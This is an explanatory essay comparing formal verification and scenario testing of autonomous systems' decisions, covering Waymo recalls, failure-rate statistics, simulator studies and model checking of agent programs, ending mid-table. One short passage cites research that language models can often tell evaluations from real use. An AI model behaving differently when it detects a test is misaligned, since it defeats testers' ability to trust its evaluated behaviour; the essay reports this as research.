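# Why formal verification checks how an autonomous system decides and not only what it does in tests

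## Autonomous decisions and the ways of checking them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. Robotaxis, unmanned aircraft and planetary rovers are autonomous to different degrees. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher distinguish autonomous systems from automatic systems, which follow a script, and adaptive systems, which adjust to their surroundings through continuous feedback. A legged robot that takes shorter steps on ice is adaptive. In their view, it becomes autonomous once it can also leave its straight path to look at something interesting, though they admit that the boundary is hard to draw.

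Formal verification uses mathematics to check that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the model allows. Engineers have applied it to computer hardware, communication protocols and wheel brakes. In *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster argued that it should also be used to check what autonomous systems decide and why.

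Their argument matters to anyone assessing such a system, who must judge how a system that has passed its tests will decide in situations nobody tried. On April 20, 2026, for example, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, and Waymo later recalled 3,791 cars, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that the software had recognised the hazard and slowed the car, but then let it carry on into the water. The error was therefore in the decision rather than the detection. Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week, but these gave it little evidence of how its cars would handle deep water on a fast road, however much they showed about ordinary streets.

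An autonomous system's decisions need to be checked again after a repair. By November 2025, Waymo had updated its whole fleet because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The US road-safety regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

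### Sensing and control below, decisions above

Many autonomous systems have a layered design. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes one example, a small robot for inspecting nuclear stores. The robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a commercial four-wheel-drive model. At the bottom is a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding objects. Software flattens its point cloud into a two-dimensional scan, estimates the robot's movement from successive scans, and locates the robot on a stored map. A route planner then turns the next inspection point into velocity commands for the wheels. This part of the system works with continuous quantities such as distance and velocity. Much of it is also probabilistic, so sensor noise or a bad position estimate can occasionally produce an unsafe movement.

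A decision procedure sits above it and chooses what the autonomous system does next. On this robot, the decision procedure has a single plan. When some distance in the scan falls below five centimetres, interface code sends the decision procedure a percept, "too_close". A percept is a piece of information that the sensing part passes up. The decision procedure then issues a stop action and records that the robot has stopped. A go-between program, which normally forwards the planner's velocity commands to the wheels, sends zeros instead. The decision procedure receives only the percept and never handles the five-centimetre threshold or the cloud of points.

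In some designs, the route planner makes the routine choices and the upper layer only guards them. In others, the upper layer does much more. *Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher, 2015) explains this division using the example of an aircraft. The autopilot holds a path, keeps the aircraft level and plans a route around obstacles, while the pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. In an unmanned aircraft, a program makes the pilot's decisions.

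The division matters for checking because continuous control has an enormous, perhaps infinite, number of possibilities, while the decision procedure usually moves among a limited number of distinct situations. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore check each layer differently, using tests in real surroundings for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation for the continuous control, and formal verification for the decisions. Designers following this approach also try to keep the decision layer small. In Muehlhauser's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that rules stay fairly readable as their number grows but that the proof methods do not scale so well. Asked to compare 100,000 rules with a network of 100,000 nodes, he hoped that a good rule language would reduce the rules to 1,000 or even 100.

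Nobody seems to know exactly how common the design is. Fisher had only anecdotal evidence, from talks with aerospace and automotive engineers, that its use was growing. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) still describes spacecraft this way, as a stack of layers from the operator's intent, through a mission planner, down to the vehicle's actuators. However, a separate decision layer need not consist of readable rules. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a specialist workshop, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between rules and learning as a compromise, because rule-based decision-making is often more transparent and easier to verify, but learned decision-making typically scales better.

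### Testing, simulation, monitoring and proof

Any check needs something to check against. A specification is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the inspection robot the requirement in English was that it must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres. Benjumea and her co-authors turned this into a formula of temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time:

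G (too_close → F stopped)

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". The formula is weaker than the sentence because it replaces "immediately" with "eventually". The verification tool cannot express deadlines.

Testing means running the system in a scenario, one concrete situation, and judging what it does. In the laboratory, the team set out cones and barrels, shifted some from their mapped positions, and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold. Simulation does the same in software, in this case with a model of a nuclear waste store where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The stop rule fired so often that the team retuned the route planner, and the rule kept firing afterwards. This is decent evidence that the robot needed the rule, and a proof about the rule alone could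 not have provided it.

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports when the system breaks a stated condition. Because it checks the run in progress, it can catch situations that no designer foresaw. In one of the case studies that Farrell and colleagues collect, on a robot arm for grasping space debris, monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately injected. The experiments also exposed requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation but ran into the limits of the physical hardware. However, a monitor reports a violation only once it has happened. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that for some critical properties a violation is unacceptable even if the monitor detects it. The inspection robot partly avoids this problem because its decision procedure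 is itself a monitor that can stop the wheels.

The formal verification technique that matters most here is model checking, which systematically explores every state that a system or model can reach. A state is everything that determines what a program can do next. For the robot's decision procedure, this is little more than whether "too_close" has arrived, whether the program has recorded a stop, and how far it has got through its plan. The model checker, AJPF, follows every possible execution (a later section explains the search). *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation rather than a separate description of it.

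If the property holds in every execution, the check succeeds. Otherwise the tool returns a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the property. A failed proof can be as useful as a successful one. One example in the 2013 article is a satellite that has to return to its path after a broken fuel line knocks it off. The team tried and failed to prove that it would always get back, which led them to several bugs. In one, a request to go somewhere else arrived during the recovery, and the program tried to move the satellite to two places at once. To find this bug by testing, a tester would have had to think of sending that request at that moment.

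Fisher and colleagues argue that an exhaustive check can show that a bad behaviour never occurs, which no number of tests can do. They also stress that the result is only as good as the model and the requirement used in the check. For the inspection robot, model checking covers the step from percept to stop, and a separate proof, about a model of the go-between program, covers the step from stop request to zero velocity. The team could learn whether the LiDAR picks up a barrel only from the laboratory and, less directly, from simulation. None of this establishes that stopping is safe, because the robot might halt right next to a hazard, as Benjumea and colleagues observe.

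### The 2013 argument: what, when and why

Engineers typically ask what ordinary software does and when it does it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster claim that when software makes its own decisions, it is often vital to also know why it chose to do what it did.

A program can act autonomously and still be opaque. A neural network can steer a vehicle, for example, but the reasons for its actions are hard to recover. One proposal is therefore to make the decision procedure a rational agent, a program written with explicit beliefs, goals and plans so that a person can read its reasons. A belief here is an item of information that the program stores and that may be false; the term doesn't imply consciousness. Suppose such a program has the goal of eating. If it believes that it has money and no food, its plan is to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and store the belief that it has eaten. Anyone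 who wants to know why the program went to the shop can find the reason in the plan.

The next step is to limit what the proof covers. No one has an exact model of the real world, so no one can prove what every action will bring about. A proof can show, however, that the program never chooses an option that it has itself classed as dangerous. Whether it classed the option correctly is a separate question for the people who analyse the sensors. The 2013 article therefore covers only whether the system chooses correctly given its beliefs, and leaves the accuracy of those beliefs to other methods. An assessor who overlooked this restriction would greatly overestimate what the proof shows.

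The authors defend the restriction by comparing the program with a human pilot. Safety arguments for aircraft usually simply assume that a pilot with the right information will act to keep the aircraft safe. That assumption loses its basis when a program replaces the pilot, but the program, unlike the pilot, can be inspected. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), by Matt Luckcuck, makes the same comparison and calls this an opportunity that designers should not waste.

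For many safety requirements, an autonomous system's reasons hardly matter as long as its choices are right. A robot that stops for a silly reason still avoids the collision. Fisher and colleagues describe a case where the reasons do matter. Two cars exceed the speed limit by the same amount, one because it has a false belief about the limit and the other because it believes that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid an accident. The first car needs better information about speed limits, while the second raises the question of whether the law allows such an exception (they note that in Germany it did not). An investigator who knew only the cars' speed could not tell which problem to pursue.

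### Three meanings of "how it decides"

The speeding car brings out an ambiguity. "How a system decides" can refer to any of the following:

- (a) what it decides on every possible input;
- (b) which factors its decision depends on;
- (c) which beliefs and goals led to the decision.

Let X be the set of possible inputs, where an input includes everything the decision procedure has received so far, and let d(x) be the action it chooses on input x. Suppose for simplicity that the same input always produces the same action. A claim of type (a) is that, for every x in X, the action d(x) is acceptable given x. For the flooded road, the claim might be that the car stops before reaching any water it has detected and cannot cross, whatever the speed limit.

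For (b), the decision depends on a factor if there are two inputs x and x′ that differ only in that factor and for which d(x) ≠ d(x′). Waymo described its problem as specific to higher-speed roads, which suggests that the speed of the road, or something that goes along with it, affected the choice. Determining whether the speed itself did would require changing only the road speed while holding the water, the weather and the traffic fixed.

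Beliefs and goals are another matter. At least two stories fit what the regulator described. The software may have stored a false estimate that the water was shallow enough to cross, or it may have had the water down as impassable and still preferred slowing to stopping on a fast road. The car moves in the same way in both stories. (This supposes that the software stores anything so legible, which a learned system need not do.)

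What the system decides and what its decisions depend on are both facts about how its outputs relate to its inputs, so someone with a complete table of d could determine both without examining the program. They would need access to the program's internals to find the system's beliefs and goals, which the table does not contain.

Two hypothetical versions of the inspection robot's program could stop for different reasons. When version A receives "too_close", it stores the belief that an obstacle is near and stops to avoid hitting it. When version B receives the same input, it stores the belief that the robot has reached an inspection point and stops to let the camera work. Both versions stop on the same inputs, so neither behavioural tests nor a proof about inputs and outputs can distinguish them. If a programmer then adds a rule to both that makes the robot creep forward at inspection points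 for a sharper picture, version A will still stop near obstacles, but version B will drive into them. Checking inputs and outputs again would catch the fault after the rule was added, but inspecting the beliefs would have caught it beforehand.

The proofs of Fisher, Dennis and Webster combine (a) with (c). They cover every combination of percepts, and the properties they check refer to what the agent believes and intends. So far this has succeeded mostly for what *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes as relatively simple decisions in well-understood systems. The paper counts the verification of decisions by opaque AI as unsolved. For a neural network that turns camera images into steering angles, it still makes sense to ask what the network does on every image and which features of the image affect its output, though the answers may be hard to get.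 Asking which belief led it to turn left makes sense only if someone has first found something in the network that can properly be called a belief.

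## What tests on sampled scenarios can establish

Testers cannot check a system's decision on every possible input, so they run it in a sample of scenarios and infer from the results how it will behave in the others. How far they can trust this inference depends mostly on how they picked the sample and how rare the failures are.

### Building and running the scenarios

Much of this sampling for driving software now happens in simulators. Public roads are realistic, but engineers can't control the traffic on them, and dangerous situations are rare. In a simulator, they can repeat a near-collision as often as they like and set every distance and speed.

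*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) explains the four levels of detail at which engineers describe a scenario, such as overtaking. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "one car overtakes another". An abstract scenario expresses this as formal constraints, for example that the first car starts 10 to 20 metres behind the second in the same lane, moves one lane to the left, passes, and finishes 5 to 10 metres ahead in the second car's lane. A logical scenario is a family of such situations with adjustable parameters, such as the two speeds. A simulator can run only a concrete scenario, in which every value is fixed.

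Engineers have often had to write the concrete variants by hand. ROADLOGIC, an open-source tool, generates them from the abstract description within minutes. Its logic solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that satisfies the constraints, a motion planner turns the manoeuvres into realistic trajectories, and a runtime monitor rejects any simulation that doesn't match the description.

Scenario testing is less standardized for drones, because existing scenario languages mostly assume roads and traffic rules. In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) write that engineers have to re-encode the same test by hand for each simulator. They propose a system, still at an early stage, in which language models draft the scenario, translate it for the simulator and analyze the logs. Suppose a search-and-rescue drone loses the person it is tracking near dense foliage, in gusty wind and with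 poor satellite positioning. The language model would suggest follow-up tests with stronger gusts or an earlier loss of signal. A developer would review each suggestion, since language models can produce confident but wrong explanations of a failure.

Because ordinary traffic is mostly uneventful, many tools search for dangerous scenarios instead of sampling at random. A typical tool scores each run by how close the vehicle came to a collision, then alters speeds and positions to try to make the next run more dangerous. Some use genetic algorithms, which combine the parameters of two dangerous runs to try to produce one more dangerous than either.

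In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) surveyed these methods and found that many give unreliable verdicts. One tool, AV-Fuzzer, generated 192 accidents, but the other vehicles were to blame for 151 of them. Another, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four of the accidents were distinct.

A passed test can also mislead. Suppose a car joins a main road at the same constant speed as an approaching car, and the two collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, they miss each other even if the merging car ignores the traffic. Passing this test therefore shows nothing about how the car decides when to merge.

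### From clean runs to a failure rate

Suppose that the testers have drawn their scenarios well and the system passes all of them. Let p be the chance that it fails in a randomly drawn scenario. If the runs are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system fails with probability p on each run, the probability that n runs are all clean falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. If p were larger than 3/n, n runs would therefore all be clean less than one time in twenty. This is what statisticians mean when they say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n. For example, 300 clean runs give an upper bound of 1%, and 3 million give one of one in a million.

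Road deaths are so rare that test driving is a very slow way to measure how often they happen. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher, its operator would need about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸). Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

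That is the best case, since it assumes nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive to measure that rate to within 20%. The estimate would need about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. Demonstrating a 20% improvement on human drivers would take over 11 billion miles.

Software engineers in aviation met this problem long before, with stricter targets. A common requirement for the most critical flight software is fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. To show this by the 3/n bound, a single copy would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) found that demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight would take more than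 a century of testing, even with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They also argued that engineers could not avoid the problem by running several separately written versions side by side, because no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with almost no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. The observer should put the chance of it surviving a further s hours at about t/(t + s), which means roughly even odds that it will last as long again as it already has. Even odds of a billion more hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing first.

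The target for autonomous systems is not much less strict. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) puts it at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for safety-critical tasks. A fleet of 4,000 cars running continuously would need about eight and a half years to accumulate the 300 million failure-free hours.

Hardly anyone starts out knowing nothing about a car's safety. A post to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car's mileage as the only thing anyone knew about it. The writer and colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to people's prior confidence, and the answer depends heavily on how confident they were. Suppose a car is either practically perfect or causes two deaths per 100 million miles. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that it was the dangerous kind should lower that to about 12% after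 100 million miles without a death. Someone who started at 10% should go down to about 1.5%.

### What driverless miles now support

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of about 58.

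These are strong results. Three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, so luck can't explain the gap. Waymo chose the methods, but it uses crash reports that the US road-safety regulator requires and publishes, so outsiders can repeat much of the analysis. It also adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. One weakness is that the human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes, and Waymo corrects for this only in the any-injury comparison. Missing human crashes would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

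The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths and serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely rule out a death rate equal to theirs. The fleet has only now come close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's most favourable case.

An average can also combine very different results. Waymo's injury crashes were 96% below the human figure for collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% below for front-to-rear collisions. Situations as rare as the flooded road hardly affect the overall figure. An assessor can reasonably conclude from these data that the cars have been much safer than human drivers where they have driven, but not that they choose well in a particular rare situation.

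### What the inference takes for granted

The 3/n bound applies only if the tests come from the same conditions as the later use. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. An assessor will not learn much about driving on a freeway in a snowstorm from more miles on the same streets. Simulated miles are even weaker evidence unless someone can show how they correspond to real traffic. Sifakis says that the number of simulated miles alone has no technical value.

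The system must also stay the same, so strictly speaking, every software update resets n to zero. Engineers can often argue that a small change leaves most behaviour alone, and they may well be right, but they have to base that argument on the software itself because the miles driven before the update can't establish it. Waymo's school-bus update is a good reason to be cautious about such arguments.

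Finally, test results apply to real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Volkswagen deliberately broke this assumption by installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Recent language models may break it without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that several models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance.

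### One bad input in four billion

Even when all these conditions hold, random tests can easily miss a fault with a rare trigger. Suppose a decision procedure reads a 32-bit input and makes a dangerous choice on exactly one of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) equally likely values. A million random tests have only about a 0.02% chance of including that value.

Their statistics would be sound. A million clean tests put the failure rate below three in a million, and the true rate is more than 10,000 times lower. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often the system decides. A device that makes one decision a day will probably never meet the bad value. If 4,000 cars each make ten decisions a second, one of them will meet it about every 30 hours. And if an attacker learns the value, its rarity no longer protects the system.

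Real inputs are not evenly spread, which can help or hinder testing. A combination that testers never thought to try may be common in the field. The request that the satellite program handled incorrectly in the 2013 article was unusual only in its timing.

### Making rare failures easier to find

Testers can do much better than random sampling if they know which scenarios are likely to be dangerous. Li and colleagues describe two techniques for estimating the rate of rare failures.

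With importance sampling, testers run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality and then correct for the difference. If a scenario x has real-world probability p(x) and the testers draw it with probability q(x), each failure in x counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. Suppose the car in front brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and the system crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The crash rate is then one in a million, so random testing would take a million runs on average to produce one crash. If the testers make the front car brake hard in half of all runs, they will see a crash about every 200 runs. Each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, so the estimated rate is still one in a million. However, the testers need to know how often drivers really brake hard, and an error in that figure causes a proportional error in the estimate.

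Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Perhaps one encounter in 100 brings the cars within 10 metres of each other, one in 100 of those brings them within 2 metres, and one in 100 of those ends in a collision. Testers can estimate the probability of each step from a few thousand runs and multiply the results to get a collision probability of one in a million.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely ways a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for testing software that warns pilots of other aircraft. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise and the movements of the other aircraft. It is rewarded for causing a collision and penalized for each improbable disturbance. Over many runs, it learns to cause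 collisions through fairly likely disturbances, and these are the failures engineers most need to fix. But the method produces examples of failure without estimating how often the system fails, and it may find none because it did not try the scenarios that cause them.

All these techniques would be nearly useless against the 32-bit fault. They work because most crashes are surrounded by near misses, which guide the search. But the values on either side of the one that triggers the 32-bit fault lead to ordinary decisions, so they give the search no guidance. Such faults are much more typical of discrete decisions than of continuous control, where a small change in distance or speed usually has a small effect.

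### Hard scenarios and easier ones

Sifakis argues against another way to reduce testing, which is to run driving software through only the hardest scenarios. Engineers have long tested real-time software under its maximum load, assuming, as he puts it, that "if it can handle the worst, it can handle the best." He cites simulator experiments he co-authored to argue that this assumption does not hold for driving software, so testers cannot skip the milder scenarios.

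The experiments in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) used four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones supplied with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. Each autopilot had to merge, change lanes, cross at a yield sign and cross at traffic lights. In most tests, another car was approaching with right of way and a third stood further along the route, so the autopilot had to choose between waiting and going. The team used the braking and acceleration of the autopilot's car to calculate how much room it needed to go safely, then varied the distances of the other two cars around those values.

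If an autopilot goes safely with a certain amount of room, it should also cope when either of the other cars is further away. It could always drive exactly as before. Apollo did not follow this pattern. In one series it was changing lanes at 10 metres per second, with another car approaching from 60 metres away. The researchers changed only the distance to the car ahead in the new lane:

| Distance to the car ahead | What happened |
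|---|---|
| 0 to 35 m | Apollo waited safely |
| 40 to 55 m | Apollo changed lanes and there was a crash |
| 60 to 70 m | Apollo changed lanes safely |
| 75 to 320 m | Apollo changed lanes and there was a crash |

The team calculated that Apollo could count on a safe lane change only if the approaching car was at least 89.6 metres away, so it should have waited every time. A tester who tried 60, 65 and 70 metres would have seen three passes, and might have concluded that a longer gap could only help. The researchers had switched off Apollo's multithreading to make its behaviour repeatable, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the pattern.

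Across all four autopilots, 3,962 of 14,506 tests (27%) exposed defects. These included crashes, broken traffic rules, software failures and cars that stopped in the way of others. The figure is not a failure rate for ordinary driving, since the tests concentrated on situations close to the limit.

In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues added four autopilots in which neural networks do most of the processing from camera image to steering, for a total of eight. Five of the eight, Apollo and all four neural autopilots, passed a hard case and then had a safety failure in an easier one. In the situations where this happened, it affected 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests.

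Simplified scenarios can also mislead testers. LMDrive, one of the neural autopilots, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car should have made no difference. Waiting was safe here, but testers could not assume that a result with one approaching car would hold with two.

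Even Apollo's braking was inconsistent. It needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started at that speed than when it had just slowed from 30 to 27.5. A successful stop from 30 metres per second therefore didn't guarantee one from 27.5.

Most of the failures were in the hard cases, near the point where an autopilot switches from waiting to going, so testing hard cases is worthwhile. The unexpected failures in easier cases were a small minority, but a few per cent is still a very high rate compared with a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and nobody could have predicted where these failures would fall. The software was open-source and mostly built for research. A company like Waymo may well do better, but an assessor would want to see that tested before relying on it.

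### What sampling does well

Sampling has advantages over proof because it exercises the whole system at once, including the sensors, the timing and the connections between components. In the lane-change tests, for example, Apollo had 667 software failures, mostly because it could not find a feasible plan once it was moving. A proof that covered only the choice between waiting and going would probably have missed these failures.

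Testers also don't need a formal specification. They need some way to tell a pass from a fail, but they can recognize a collision between two cars without defining safe driving in temporal logic. Often they discover what the requirement should have been only when they see the system do something it shouldn't.

Sampling can also measure how often things happen in practice. No proof about Waymo's software could have established that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, because that figure depends on other drivers, the weather and the streets where passengers want to go.

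Li and colleagues go further in the 2024 paper. They conclude that testing is the only option for a complete driving system, because its surroundings are too complex and its perception software is too much of a black box for verification to be practically possible. Fisher, Dennis and Webster proposed verifying only the part that decides, so this objection does not rule out their proposal. Li and colleagues also recommend that designers use AI only for perception and build the decision-making with traditional techniques, which would leave a decision procedure that a verifier could examine.

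## How a model checker examines every decision a program can make

A decision procedure built with traditional techniques is a program, and a model checker can explore every run of a program that has a finite and manageable number of states. It can therefore find a fault that occurs once in a billion runs as easily as one that occurs in every second run. The number of states limits what it can check, and that number can grow very fast.

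### Searching for a run that breaks the property

Fisher explains the search with a short program that sets x to 1, 2, 3 or 4 at random. While x is not 2, the program adds 1 if x is less than 2 and subtracts 1 if x is more than 2. The requirement is that x eventually equals 2.

The model checker follows all four branches of the random choice. In one, x is 2 from the start. In the others, x goes from 1 to 2, from 3 to 2, or from 4 through 3 to 2. The checker tests these runs with an automaton, a simple machine made of states and arrows between them. The automaton accepts exactly the runs that break the requirement, which here are those in which x is never 2. It has a single state, with one arrow back to that state that it can follow only while x is not 2.

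The checker moves the program and the automaton forward together. When x goes from 4 through 3 to 2, the automaton takes two steps and then gets stuck. It gets stuck on the other three runs as well, so no run of the program breaks the requirement. In general, a program P satisfies a property φ if none of its runs satisfies the opposite of φ:

Runs(P) ∩ Runs(¬φ) = ∅

If a programmer leaves out the line that adds 1, the program loops forever when x starts at 1, and the automaton can follow each step. After one pass through the loop, the checker finds that both have returned to states it has already recorded, so they could repeat the same steps forever. It reports the starting value and the loop as a counterexample. A tester who happened to choose 1 would see only that the program had not finished yet.

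For most requirements the automaton has several states, and the checker has to search the possible pairs of a program state and an automaton state. It builds these pairs as it searches, because a complete table could be enormous, and it can stop as soon as it finds a violation.

### Checking a model and checking the code

Engineers traditionally write a simplified model of a program in the model checker's own language, rather than giving the checker the program itself. In 1997 a NASA team did this for part of the Remote Agent, a program that was to control the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without help from the ground. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the team needed about 12 person-weeks to turn roughly 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model for SPIN, a widely used model checker. SPIN then took no more than 20 seconds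 to search each version of the model. The team found five errors, one of which only wasted time, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

One error was in a background task that checked for new events and, if there were none, suspended itself until the next one. If an event arrived between the check and the suspension, the task missed it.

The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on May 17, 1999. By the next morning it had failed to carry out a command, because two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same kind of error that SPIN had found two years earlier, but in a part of the program the team had not modelled. The error required such unlikely timing that it had not appeared in over 300 hours of system tests.

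This is good evidence that exhaustive search can find faults that testers miss and that matter in practice. It also shows the weakness of hand-built models. They take so much skilled work that engineers may model only part of a program, and each simplification can leave an error out of the model. Havelund and his co-authors admit that they made most of their simplifications informally, without proving that they preserved the program's errors.

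NASA responded by developing Java PathFinder. The first version automatically translated Java programs into SPIN models. Later versions run the Java program itself, without a separate model, inside a modified virtual machine, the software that executes Java code. This virtual machine records every point where the program could have taken more than one branch, and it can return to that point and take another.

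AJPF, the checker that Benjumea's team used for the inspection robot, extends Java PathFinder to rational agents. Dennis, Fisher and Webster describe how it works in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*. AJPF numbers each state it reaches and records which of the property's statements are true there. To check a statement such as "the agent believes it has reached its destination", it looks for a matching entry among the agent's stored beliefs. It then combines the resulting graph of states with the automaton for the opposite of the property.

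With AJPF, nobody has to write a model or show that it matches the program, and a certification authority gets evidence about the software that will actually run. The check happens before the agent operates, so it does not slow the agent down. However, the only actual code it checks is the agent's, with a stand-in replacing the sensors and the outside world. Agent programs also need an interpreter, and many agent languages have a faster one than AJPF uses. A developer who verifies a program with one interpreter and deploys it with another has to trust that the two behave alike, much as a C programmer trusts that two compilers do.

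AJPF is also slow, because its virtual machine is itself a Java program running on an ordinary virtual machine. Checks typically take minutes or hours, and in extreme cases days, whereas SPIN would check a model in seconds. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which concerns a different agent language, singles out AJPF as particularly slow. As a compromise, engineers can use AJPF to generate the graph of states once and then pass it to a faster checker, which saves time if they want to check many properties of the same program. They can also pass the graph to PRISM, which can calculate probabilities, such as how likely a robot is to drop what it is carrying.

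### Supplying every combination of percepts

In Fisher's small program, the only uncertainty was one random number at the start. A robot's decision procedure keeps receiving new information, and its next decision may depend on any of it. To handle this, the 2013 article treats every percept as a random choice.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) first list the percepts that the agent can receive, using the code that turns sensor readings into percepts. They then replace the sensors and the world with a short program, the verification environment, which gives the agent a random selection from the list. Whenever the model checker, AJPF, reaches one of these random choices, it explores every outcome.

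An environment like this is an over-approximation, which means it allows everything the real environment can do and possibly more. If the agent never breaks a rule in this environment, it will not break that rule in the real one. But a counterexample may rely on a combination of percepts that never occurs in reality, so an engineer has to decide whether each counterexample is a fault or a false alarm.

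The guarantee also depends on the list of percepts being complete. Dennis and her co-authors wrote theirs by hand, and they hope to automate this so that no percept is overlooked. They also let percepts change only when the agent acts, as if its reasoning took no time. This keeps the search smaller, but the check could miss a fault that appears only when new information arrives while the agent is reasoning.

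Some requirements cannot be proved if the environment can do anything at all. One of the team's examples is a robot that searches a grid for an earthquake survivor. Nobody can prove that the robot will find the survivor if it might never receive the percept "human". However, AJPF could prove for a three-by-three grid that a robot that never sees a human will eventually believe it has visited every square. The team then assumed that the sensors and motors work and that the survivor stays still, from which it follows that the robot finds the survivor. If the survivor can move, the proof fails because the two could keep missing each other.

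### A cruise control with one condition missing

Dennis and colleagues also wrote an agent for adaptive cruise control, which brings a car up to the speed limit while keeping a safe distance from the car in front. The agent receives four yes/no percepts, which can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways: whether the distance is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is pressing the accelerator, and whether the driver is braking.

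Only two of the agent's plans make the car accelerate, and both require the agent to believe that the distance is safe. The first serves the goal of reaching the speed limit, and also requires the agent to believe that the driver is using neither pedal. The second starts when the driver presses the accelerator, and also requires the agent to believe that the driver is not braking.

The property to check is that the agent accelerates only if it believes it is safe to do so. With B for "the agent believes" and G again for "at every moment", this is

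G (accelerates → B safe)

The opposite of the property is that at some moment the agent accelerates without believing that the distance is safe. The automaton for this opposite stays in its first state unless such a moment occurs, and then moves to a second state. AJPF found no run in which this happens, so the published program has the property.

In a hypothetical variation, a programmer deletes the safety condition from the plan that obeys the driver. The table compares this version with the original. Each row covers two of the 16 combinations, one with the car at the speed limit and one with the car below it.

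| Distance believed safe | Driver accelerates | Driver brakes | Published program | Safety condition deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Can accelerate if below the limit | Can accelerate if below the limit |
| Yes | Yes | No | Can accelerate | Can accelerate |
| Yes | No | Yes | Does not accelerate | Does not accelerate |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not accelerate | Does not accelerate |
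| No | No | No | Does not accelerate | Does not accelerate |
| No | Yes | No | Does not accelerate | Can accelerate, breaking the property |
| No | No | Yes | Does not accelerate | Does not accelerate |
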